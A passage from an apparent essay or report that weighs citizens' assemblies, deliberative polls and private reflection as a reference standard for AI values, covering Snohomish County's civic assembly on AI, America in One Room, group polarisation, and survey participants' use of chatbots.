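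Most workshop participants had a professional background in technology. Participedia considers this an advantage because it made the discussion more focused, and it may have helped with drafting regulations. But people who work with new technology are a poor guide to what the rest of Taiwan would conclude, and they were probably among the first to use chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project expected the results to enter government policy over the following year. The outcomes Participedia records are general, such as state-led training for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

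Some of the people behind these experiments hope that better AI will improve deliberation and that better deliberation will in turn guide AI. Their paper *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a public "signal" of the will of humanity that governments, companies and AI systems would follow. It defines a person's will as their considered preferences across all possible futures, and represents humanity's will as a matrix with one row for each human being.

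No organiser could fill in such a matrix just by asking people, so most of the entries would have to be estimates. If a language model made those estimates and developers then trained models on them, AI would again be learning partly from itself. AI-free mini-publics could check a small sample of the entries, which is more feasible than supplying the whole training signal.

### The Snohomish County assembly

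Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 people. In 2025 two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, reported that local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council responded with a resolution supporting a civic assembly, the usual American name for a citizens' assembly, on how the county should use AI. Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

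Civic Genius sent letters to 15,000 addresses, delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, and selected a demographically balanced group from the people who replied. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give the size of the group as 40, and the latter says it deliberated over three weekends. But *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, which quotes the organiser at length, says 32 people came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. The assembly was closer to a citizens' jury in size and length.

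KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of the meetings. Its reporter also spoke to the assembly about his earlier work. On the first weekend, members questioned experts in technology, law and government, and studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including one that suggests questions to the people who answer emergency calls. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes such as a heart attack victim trying to get help from an obtuse AI operator, then posted ideas on the walls for others to criticise. On the last weekend, they edited their proposals and voted anonymously by phone.

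Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals won the 80 per cent support needed to pass. Participants wanted humans to make all final decisions and the county to tell residents whenever they were dealing with an AI system. They also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem.

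A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or class of jobs, failed with 79 per cent support. If all 29 members voted, it received 23 votes, one short of the 24 it needed, and selecting one different member in the draw might have reversed the outcome. A council that receives only the list of approved proposals would not see how close this one came, so anyone who uses such an assembly as a reference should work from the percentages.

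The assembly seems to have kept AI out of its sessions mostly because its methods were traditional. Human facilitators led the groups, and neither KNKX nor the organisers mention any use of AI to inform members, summarise their views or draft proposals. They don't mention a rule against it either. Members went home between weekends, for five weeks in all, and could have used AI there. One of them, a software engineer, used it every day at work.

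The results would also be awkward to use in a test like DeliberationBench, because the Snohomish members wrote the proposals, so nobody could have surveyed them on the proposals beforehand. Researchers could still ask other residents to vote on the finished proposals, have half of them discuss the proposals with a chatbot first, and see which half came closer to the assembly's votes. But many of the proposals concern audits, appeals and budgets, and would reveal little about the values a chatbot should follow.

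Members presented their report to the council on 8 July 2026. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of it a few days later. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* says that the council had agreed in advance to respond to the proposals, a weaker promise than agreeing to adopt them. Jared Mead, one of the councillors who sponsored the assembly, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every proposal, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, FIDE North America was to advise on the design and evaluate the process. An evaluation by an organisation that had no part in the design would be more convincing.

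### Plans for a global assembly

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, want an assembly to help decide how fast the most powerful AI systems should advance. Both had already argued for random selection in AI governance in Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. They made their newer proposal in Landemore and Tang (2026), *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, after Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for slowing the pace of improvement and OpenAI's chief executive agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that such agreement changes little while each company fears that its rivals will keep racing, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

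They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If p is the chance that the other side slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it beats racing only when p is above three quarters. Neither side needs to be forced to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will.

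Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Outside evaluators can inspect the companies' systems, but the companies bring them in and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to rely on them. Landemore and Tang propose as the witness a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

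The argument depends on the payoffs. If a company values a lead over a slower rival at 5 instead of 3, it will race even if it is certain that the rival has slowed down, so no witness can help. Landemore and Tang reply in effect that a lead is worth less than that because the race could ruin the leader too, but a company or government has to believe this before assurance can work. A group of citizens also cannot see for itself what is happening inside a data centre. It could do something closer to what *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately by widely accepted norms.

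An assembly that is independent of every AI company can still depend on AI, because members from all over the world would need translation between many languages and AI is the cheap way to provide it. Landemore plans for AI from the start in the essay she wrote alone, a month before the joint one. Her plan would first use language models to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a global constitution for AI within months. People would then revise it in online discussions with AI facilitators. Finally, citizens' assemblies in every country would lead to a global assembly with the power to ratify, amend or replace the text. She would prefer to deliberate in person but doubts there is time.

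Landemore concedes that current models compress the world's moral diversity and that their values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. The later stages of her plan are supposed to correct this. But an assembly that starts from a draft will spend much of its time discussing the draft's issues in the draft's terms. Some of the national assemblies could write their own texts before seeing the AI-assisted one, and comparing the texts would help show what the models had added or lost. AI can also be used in a process before any citizen takes part. Noema, the magazine that published the essay, disclosed that Landemore had used Claude to brainstorm how the parts of her plan would fit together.

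Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, starts from local groups and wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, and scheduled workshops for September to design a toolkit that communities could use to hold their own assemblies. The campaign is still developing the means to deliberate, so it has no body of verdicts to compare with an AI system's. The toolkit could matter more for a reference standard than any single assembly, because many groups could use it to answer the same questions by the same method. That would require shared questions, selection by lottery and a rule on the use of AI. If each community chooses its own question, the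 results may serve local decisions well, but researchers will have little to compare.

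## Why trust people's views after deliberation more than their views before it?

The main reason to doubt people's views before deliberation is that most people have had little incentive to think hard about most public questions. One voter among millions almost never decides an outcome, so she gains little by spending an evening studying trade treaties. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that people also tend to discuss politics with those who already agree with them. The opinions a survey collects may therefore rest on one side's arguments. When a dozen strangers deliberate, each person's opinion counts for more, and somebody is likely to disagree with it.

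A deliberative poll is meant to give people better conditions for thinking. The case for trusting its result has three premises: the sample resembles the public, the information is fair to the competing sides, and people change their minds because of reasons. In *Change for the Better*, the political scientist Michael Neblo calls the third premise "buried". Theorists explain why good deliberation is valuable, and researchers show that real deliberation changes opinions, but those changes are improvements only if they happen the way the theorists describe. If people change their minds because of status or conformity, deliberation could make social inequalities worse.

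### America in One Room

The 2019 deliberative poll America in One Room, one of the four that DeliberationBench is based on, provides evidence on all three premises. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from its nationally representative survey panel, and 523 of them completed a long weekend of discussion in Dallas. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaires over the same period but received no briefing and joined no discussions.

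The participants considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend and rated every proposal privately from 0 to 10.

Fishkin and his colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. To qualify, a proposal had to have at least 15 per cent of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other, with most of each party leaning the same way as its extreme members. Some of the largest shifts were these:

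| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

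Over the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The depolarisation was statistically significant relative to the control group on 20, including the trade agreement, where the gap barely narrowed but both parties ended up in favour. The comparison with the control group matters because someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only move inwards. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

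Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Participants who started with the most extreme opinions warmed the most.

The sample was good but not perfectly representative of the country, even apart from the sampling error in any group of 523. A later paper by the same team reports that, before the event, the deliberators were slightly more liberal than the control group, and the share with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower. People who will give up a weekend to discuss politics evidently differ from people who will only fill in a questionnaire. Because everyone was a registered voter, the discussion of what should happen to undocumented immigrants included none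 of them.

An advisory committee and experts from both parties checked the briefing materials for fairness. More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests that the moderators were neutral, but it is weaker evidence that the briefing was fair, because participants would find it hard to notice a missing argument.

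The evidence that reasons changed people's minds is mixed. Helena's *America in One Room*, a summary by the organisation that convened the event, reports that participants' average score on seven factual questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent, while the control group's rose by one point. Many of the opinion changes also went against party loyalty, and participants gave sensible reasons for them. Democrats worried about the cost of some proposals given the national debt, and about imposing one minimum wage on places with different conditions. But the facts participants learned were not necessarily what changed their minds, even though both happened over the same weekend.

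In earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Fishkin and colleagues use this to justify bringing people together. They cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try harder to be accurate, not just to defend what they already believe, when they expect to justify their judgements to others. But the polling result also casts doubt on the premise about reasons. If people's opinions change little when they read the arguments but a lot when they discuss them, the change may be due to the other people present rather than the arguments.

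### What lasted

Ten months later, most of the change had gone. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 divisive proposals into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and surveyed both groups again in July 2020. The deliberators' average scores were:

| Issue | Before | Straight after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
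| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

The weekend moved people to the left on four issues and to the right on the economy, so it did not always favour one side. By July, about 70 per cent of the shift on immigration and more than 80 per cent of the shift on foreign policy had disappeared, but almost all of the small shift on health care remained. The overall lasting effect seems to disappear when compared with changes in the control group over the same months. The warmer feelings between the parties also faded.

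Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation is supposed to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and participants go back to their usual friends and news sources. This answer is fair but incomplete. A verdict isn't wrong just because a juror has forgotten the evidence a year later, but opinions would also revert if they had depended on the approval of a group that no longer met. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by sending former participants a written reminder of the arguments. If their opinions returned to where they were at the end of the weekend, forgetting would be the better explanation.

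Even if forgetting explains all of it, by the following summer an AI system trained on considered judgements could fail to match the views of even the people who took part.

The deliberators' interest in politics lasted better than their opinions. They followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group did and were more likely to think their political opinions worth listening to. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the deliberators and by 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", but part of it existed before the weekend, when the Democrats' lead over the Republicans in party membership was about eight points larger among the deliberators. The shift in policy opinions over the weekend accounts for only about a two-point rise in the probability of intending to vote for Biden. A statistical model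 that allowed for people's earlier characteristics still underestimated Biden's support among deliberators with middling policy scores, so the weekend probably had some effect on votes, though much less than the raw gap suggests.

### Did people reconsider, or just drift together?

If participants simply drift towards the middle of their group, the most enthusiastic person before the discussion will usually still be the most enthusiastic afterwards. If they reconsider, some supporters and doubters will switch sides. Goyal and colleagues measure this reordering, or opinion mixing, with Kendall's τ, which can distinguish drift from reconsideration.

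Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and the discussion could end in either of two ways:

| Person | Before | After, if people drift | After, if people reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cara | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Eve | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Both endings contain the same five ratings. The average stays at 5 and the variance falls from 10 to 2.5, so a pollster who looked only at these figures would think the same thing had happened. The two endings differ in τ:

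τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) ÷ all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. When people drift, all ten pairs keep their order and τ is 1. When they reconsider, Ana overtakes Ben, while Ana, Cara and Dev all overtake Eve. Six pairs keep their order and four swap, so τ is (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2.

Real surveys produce many ties, which Goyal and colleagues break by adding a small random number to each person's rating. Each person keeps the same number before and after deliberation, so two people who tie both times do not count as having swapped order.

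They applied the measure to two online polls organised with Meta. The 2022 poll, about bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 deliberators in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, about chatbots, covered four countries. In 2022 the median τ was 0.248 among deliberators and 0.296 in the control group. τ was lower among deliberators on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

But the extra mixing is small. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2, which is about 62 per cent for the 2022 deliberators and 65 per cent for the control group. Deliberation therefore caused roughly two or three extra swaps in every hundred pairs. Over a third of pairs swapped even in the control group, where nobody had deliberated. Many individual answers to a first survey are evidently unsteady, which is a reason not to treat them as firm convictions. Survey averages are steadier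 because much of the unsteadiness cancels out.

Extra mixing could also mean that deliberation left people less certain, so they answered more erratically. A third survey would help settle this. If participants had formed more considered views, their order should change less between the second and third surveys than the control group's. Researchers could already try this with America in One Room, where both groups answered the policy questions three times.

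Goyal and colleagues also estimated how much students' opinions shifted with what their group said. They scored each statement 0 for opposing a proposal, 1 for neutral and 2 for supporting it. In groups whose average was one point higher, members' opinions moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the 0–10 scale. Among members who had said nothing about the proposal, the difference was 1.2 points. Because these silent members had made no public statement, a wish to look consistent cannot explain their change, though they may have followed the majority.

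The extra shift in views that went with examples and anecdotes was also larger among silent members. Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. It is some evidence, but a vivid anecdote can persuade people without being a good reason. The briefing materials may also have influenced both what people said and their final views.

### Group polarisation

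The best-known argument against trusting group discussion comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), he argues that a group that leans one way before a discussion tends to lean further that way afterwards. He says this happens because most of the arguments members hear favour the side they already lean towards, and because people adjust their positions to keep the others' good opinion. In *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, he describes a Colorado experiment in which liberals and conservatives discussed a climate treaty and affirmative action. Liberals became more favourable to both, and conservatives more opposed.

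Deliberative polls try to remove both causes. Random assignment mixes people with different opinions, briefings supply arguments that the group might lack, and participants give their final answers in private. Sunstein accepted in 1999 that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and he credited their distinctive setting, in which the organisers provide material on each issue. The two sides therefore largely agree that discussion can make people more extreme, but that a particular way of organising it seems to prevent this. For the wider field, Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty studies that split about evenly between reporting more polarisation after deliberation and reporting less.

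Random assignment protects a group from one-sided discussion only if the public disagrees. If one person in ten holds a view, about a quarter of randomly drawn groups of 13 will contain nobody who holds it (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). Those groups depend entirely on the briefing and the moderator for arguments for that view.

### Unequal voice and conformity

The political theorist Lynn Sanders raised a different objection in her 1997 article *Against Deliberation*. People who are more used to speaking in public and being taken seriously are often those who already have more power. A group may therefore defer to a confident lawyer and overlook a better point from a hesitant cleaner. Mixing people from different backgrounds would not solve this, and might make it worse by putting the lawyer and the cleaner in the same discussion.

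In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) tested whether small groups in 21 deliberative polls were dominated by some of their members, polarised, or converged in opinion. They had 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. They counted it as domination when a group's average opinion moved towards the starting opinion of its men, or of its better-educated or richer members. None of the three effects happened routinely or strongly.

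This is good evidence against the claim that advantaged members usually win the others over, but it doesn't show that everyone had an equal voice. Suppose a tenant who has been through an eviction decides not to mention it. If the group's average opinion stays where it was, the study would find no domination, even though the group never heard something important that she knows. To detect such cases, researchers would need transcripts showing who spoke and whose points others took up, and even those wouldn't include what people decided not to say.

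Conformity is harder to rule out. In Solomon Asch's experiments, which Sunstein describes, people said which of three lines matched another in length. They were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time on their own, but 36.8 per cent of the time when everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer. People who would only pretend to agree with a group can give their real views in a private questionnaire, but that doesn't help with people who come to believe the group because so many others seem sure.

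If conformity dominated, opinions should generally converge. In the 2022 Meta poll, the variance of opinion rose among deliberators on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with two in the control group. This is evidence against conformity alone, but not against conformity combined with group polarisation, because overall variance could also rise if each small group came to agree internally but the groups moved in opposite directions. Luskin and colleagues provide more useful evidence on this point because they looked within the groups and found no routine convergence. In the 2023 poll, however, variance fell among deliberators on 40 of 44 questions, so conformity may still affect particular deliberations.

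Fishkin co-wrote that study and both papers on America in One Room, and most of the other evidence comes from polls his laboratory ran. The control groups and the large number of polls make the findings credible, but results from organisers with no stake in the method would make the evidence much stronger.

### Opinions on policies and the values beneath them

An opinion about a policy depends on beliefs about its effects and on values, meaning how much the person cares about each effect. Deliberation could change either. In the earlier example of the AI assistant that notices signs of failing memory in an elderly user, one participant gives safety a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4. She believes that telling the family would prevent serious harm in 50 per cent of cases and seriously intrude on the user's privacy in 60 per cent. The safety benefit scores 0.6 × 50 = 30 and the privacy loss scores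 0.4 × 60 = 24, so she favours telling the family.

An expert then persuades her that telling the family prevents harm in only 30 per cent of cases. Her score for safety falls to 18, so she changes her mind, though her values have not changed. A second participant starts with the same weights and beliefs and accepts none of the expert's figures. But after listening to a man with early dementia, he reverses his weights. Safety now scores 20 and privacy 36, so he changes his mind too. A questionnaire about the policy would record the same change for both.

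Luskin and colleagues expect deliberation to work mainly as it did for the first participant. They define a "full-consideration" attitude as the one a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and they assume it best fits the person's values and interests. Much of America in One Room is consistent with their expectation. For example, Democrats who turned against the $15 minimum wage may have cared about low-paid workers as much as before but come to believe that one national figure would suit some places badly.

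On immigration, it is less clear whether participants changed their factual beliefs or their values. Many had relatives or acquaintances without legal status and brought their experiences into the discussion. After the weekend, 95 per cent of participants said they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. Some Republicans may have learned new facts about immigrants' lives, while others may have begun to give those lives more weight. Even if values did shift, the change may not have lasted, since most of the effect on policy opinions was gone ten months later. Hewitt and colleagues limit the claim that deliberation reduces polarisation to complex policy questions, excluding symbolic ones tied to people's identity. This also suggests that deliberation changes beliefs about policies more easily than deeper commitments.

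Organisers could find out more by asking about beliefs and values separately, before and after deliberation. If the values hardly changed, an ordinary survey might be enough to measure them, and deliberation would show which policies people support once they know the facts. Developers would then need to record the values as well as the verdict, because the verdict could become outdated when the facts changed. If the values did change, more knowledge would not by itself make the later ones better. The case for preferring them would have to depend on the fairness of the discussion.

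## Could private reflection serve instead of group discussion?

Deliberation may change opinions partly because it makes people think, which they can also do alone. For the question about the AI assistant and failing memory, organisers could send participants a booklet to work through at home. They would first answer the question and write down what matters most to them. They would then read the arguments for telling the family and for keeping quiet, write the best argument they can for the side they reject, and imagine being the elderly user and then the user's daughter. A week later they would answer again, so that the result doesn't depend on one evening's mood. Nobody would have to travel, find child care or agree on a date, so the same budget would cover far more people or questions than it would with an assembly.

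Robert Goodin (2003), a political philosopher, calls this "democratic deliberation within" and proposes it as a way for millions of people to deliberate at once. *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* (Ralston 2010) explains why Goodin thinks the alternatives fail. If only a small group deliberates, it may not reach the conclusion that the whole population would have reached. An open public debate lets everyone speak but doesn't require anyone to listen. Drawing on research on attention, Goodin adds that a person can keep about five other perspectives in mind at once, whereas people in a meeting have to take turns.

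Someone can keep five perspectives in mind and still get them wrong. A person who has never looked after a parent with dementia may imagine the daughter's position badly, and nobody is there to correct the mistake. Goodin himself wanted inner deliberation to supplement discussion, not to replace it.

### The Queensland jury

The best-known evidence for private reflection comes from a citizens' jury of twelve people. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, asked whether the jurors' attitudes changed more while receiving information or while discussing it. The jury met in January 2000 to consider the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through 30 kilometres of rainforest in far north Queensland, Australia. Environmental groups wanted to close the road, and many residents of the isolated communities at its northern end wanted to keep it.

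According to the official report, Niemeyer and Blamey's *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (2005), the jurors visited the track on the first day, questioned witnesses on the second and third, and discussed the evidence and wrote their recommendations on the fourth. They filled in surveys at the start, at the end of the third day and at the end of the fourth. According to Participedia, the researchers used 42 statements about the track to follow changes in attitudes, and the jurors also ranked five policies for its future.

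At the start, seven of the twelve jurors ranked closing the road last and two ranked it first. By the end, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last. Goodin and Niemeyer found that attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion on the last day, and they credit much of this to jurors thinking for themselves.

But the jurors also had time to talk with each other during the information phase. The second and third days included about four hours of jury sessions, and jurors could confer for up to 20 minutes before questioning a witness. They also knew they would have to write a report together. The information phase lasted three days and the discussion only one, and the information phase came first, when the jurors had the most to learn. With no control group and only twelve people, the study cannot show how much they would have changed their minds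 at home with the same material.

A late bus also affected the result. On the first day, it turned back 10 kilometres short of the river, so the jurors got out on a steep rainforest slope and never saw the communities beyond. Niemeyer and Blamey think this stop started several jurors thinking seriously about the forest, and accept that visiting the communities might have strengthened the case for the road. Private reflection would be just as sensitive to what people happen to see. A booklet with photographs of the forest but none of the communities could have the same effect as the late bus.

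A later study in Scotland suggests that the information phase matters most when people have little experience of the subject. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) examined three citizens' juries on wind farms. According to JD Supra's *Respect Your Jury's Informational Phase*, each had 14 to 18 members and met for two full days. One was in an area with a wind farm, one in an area that expected to get one, and one in an area with neither. Information influenced opinions most in the areas without a wind farm.

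These findings seem to contradict the earlier deliberative polls, in which people who received only information hardly changed their opinions. This may be because the information came in different forms. The Queensland jurors spent days questioning witnesses in person, while someone who receives a briefing paper at home may barely read it. A fair test of private reflection has to ensure that people actually reflect.

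### An experiment with both

Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, ran such a test in 2017 with 402 constituents of two US senators. The subject was immigration reform, and participants knew that the senators would receive a report on their responses. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

- In the discussion condition, 198 people joined moderated online groups of two to nine, where they watched short videos, considered the pros and cons of each approach and discussed them by text for up to an hour.
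- In the reflection condition, 102 people went through the same stages alone, in a questionnaire that made them spend a minimum time on some screens.
- In the control condition, 102 people had access to the same material but could skip it.

Everyone then answered 41 questions, which the researchers grouped into nine outcomes and put on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Compared with the control group, reflection raised the overall score by 3.3 percentage points and discussion raised it by 5.8. The difference between them was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but it did not appear on every outcome:

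| Outcome | Gain from reflection | Gain from discussion | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session | 4 points | 10 points | Yes |
| Belief that one's mind had changed | 5 points | 9 points | Yes |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 points | 9 points | Yes |
| Correct answers on a factual quiz | 7 points | 4 points | No |

The differences in trust in government and in people's sense of political influence were also too small to be clear. Minozzi and colleagues conclude that discussion has benefits, mostly in how participants experience the process, but that its drawbacks could outweigh them.

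For a standard of public values, the most important comparison is between the policies people support after discussion and those they support after private reflection. The nine outcomes don't include this, though they do include whether people thought they had changed their minds. People could enjoy discussion more and still reach the same conclusions as they would through reflection, or they could find both equally satisfying but reach opposite conclusions. The online platform asked participants which policies they favoured, and the solitary version copied each of its stages, so the researchers may already have the data to make this comparison.

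The experiment also did not test the more unusual half of Goodin's proposal, imagining the issue from other people's positions. Participants weighed advantages and drawbacks, but they did not have to imagine being an undocumented worker or a border guard. More generally, Tabero, Maier and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change* that researchers still know little about the separate effects of information, reflection and online discussion on people's opinions about important policies.

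### What other people add

The Queensland jury shows why a chance to ask questions matters. One witness said that residents used the track in the dry season to reach cheaper shops to the south. Questioning him revealed that shopping in Cooktown, to the north, might be cheaper once the full cost of the journey was included. A juror later wrote that locals used the coast road because it was "relaxing", which he did not consider a great reason to keep it open. Someone reading the witness's statement at home would have had to accept it or guess how he would answer questions about it.

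Organisers could reproduce some of this by post, by collecting readers' questions, putting them to rival experts and sending everyone the answers before the second questionnaire. It is harder to reproduce a challenge to the reader's own reasoning, because a person reflecting alone has to think of the opposing arguments herself and can choose weak ones. Minozzi and colleagues draw on a theory by Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore that people are naturally good at finding arguments for their own side, and that disagreement makes them defend or revise those arguments.

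People may not need to speak to benefit from a discussion. In the student groups that Goyal and colleagues studied, even members who said nothing about a proposal shifted their views in the direction of their group's discussion. Recordings of earlier discussions could therefore give people reflecting at home some of the benefits of a group, including hearing about experiences they would not have imagined. The recordings could also draw them towards the majority view, so organisers would need to choose ones in which both sides argue well.

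Organisers could also hold participants accountable without a meeting, by telling each one that an interviewer will ring to ask for her reasons. But she would have to satisfy only one polite stranger, and would not meet anyone whom her preferred policy would harm.

Discussion also has social risks. Mendelberg reviews research on groups in *The Deliberative Citizen* and finds that discussion sometimes produces empathy and open-mindedness but can also backfire because of social dynamics. Private reflection avoids pressure to conform, domination by confident speakers and group polarisation. This advantage is smaller if well-run groups already control these problems, as evidence from deliberative polls suggests. Minozzi and colleagues likewise found no clear sign that people without a degree, non-white participants or people who dislike conflict gained less from discussion than from reflection.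 But 81 per cent of their participants had a degree, and the sample was too small to detect moderate differences.

### Keeping AI out of the home

A moderator can ask a group to put its phones away but can't see what a person at home has open on another screen. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often people use AI to answer online surveys. In July and August 2025, they surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy, recruiting them through Prolific and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They recorded keystrokes and flagged people who copied survey questions and then pasted longer text, who pasted text for every open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI.

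| Where and how | People | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

Where organisers recruit participants evidently matters far more than how long the survey is. Asking people not to use AI may also have helped, but the fall from four people in fifty to none could easily be chance, and a true rate of 5 per cent would still produce no cases in about one sample in thirteen. Disabling copy and paste reduced suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk, but nearly three in ten participants still gave irrelevant or one-word replies, and some seem to have switched off the monitoring software.

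Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is unreliable. Every Prolific participant denied using it, including those Xu and Malkin had flagged for suspected use. The flags are not proof, since the researchers could not independently confirm who had used AI. They also collect earlier estimates of AI use from several kinds of study, most of which fall between about 20 and 45 per cent.

Professional obligations may restrain people more than payment does. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning caught about 1 to 2 per cent of its reviewers using AI against its rules. The real rate among reviewers under the ban was probably higher, because the figure leaves out undetected use and is a share of all reviewers, including those allowed to use AI. Someone who has accepted an invitation to help represent the public might take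 a ban as seriously as a reviewer does, but she would have less to lose by breaking it.

The larger problem for private reflection is AI use that Xu and Malkin deliberately did not count. They looked for written answers produced with AI and left out people who used it only to understand the questions. A participant who asks a chatbot which side has the better case and then ticks a box leaves no suspicious text behind. For a standard of public values, this matters more than using a chatbot to correct grammar. Xu and Malkin's survey also predates the wide availability of AI agents that can operate a browser and fill in a form unaided, so its rates may now be too low.

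A supervised room would prevent AI use more reliably than software that monitors people's typing. Participants could come to a local library at a time that suits them, leave their phones at the door and work through a paper booklet for two hours. One supervisor could look after a whole room, and nobody would need to train moderators or assemble balanced groups. People could still consult a chatbot during the week they are given to think before the second questionnaire. Organisers could instead take a second answer at the end of the session and a third a week later, and treat only the second as AI-free.

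Researchers could measure how much the setting matters by randomly assigning some people to reflect in the library and others to reflect at home. If both groups reached similar conclusions, reflection at home, which is cheaper, would be good enough for questions of that kind. If they didn't, possible reasons would include AI use, distraction and conversations with family.

### When reflection is enough

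Private reflection can replace group discussion where both lead to the same conclusions, and organisers can test this with an experiment. Suppose 52 per cent of a sample initially favour telling the family about failing memory. Half the sample then reflect alone, and half discuss the question in groups. If support ends at 44 per cent among those who reflected and 45 per cent among those who talked, further meetings on similar questions would add little. If it ends at 44 and 60 per cent, people in the groups either heard something that wasn't in the booklet or pushed each other towards agreement, and the organisers would need to study the discussions to find out which.

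Private reflection seems most likely to pass this test on technical subjects where people start with little knowledge and a booklet can explain most of what matters. It can supplement group discussion but not replace it when the decision mainly affects people whose lives the participants know little about, or when citizens need to write the options themselves, as they did in Snohomish County. It is also a poor basis for a binding decision, because people who disagree with the result would have no public exchange of reasons to examine.

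Private reflection can also serve as a control in tests of AI systems, which group discussion cannot. DeliberationBench compares people who talked alone with a chatbot to people who spent hours in a group, so a difference between them could come from the chatbot or from the absence of other people. For example, solitary reading might have left the gap between Democrats and Republicans as wide as the AI conversations did. Adding a group that reflected alone, without AI and for the same length of time, would show how much of the difference the chatbot caused.

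## What changes when AI is kept out of a deliberation?

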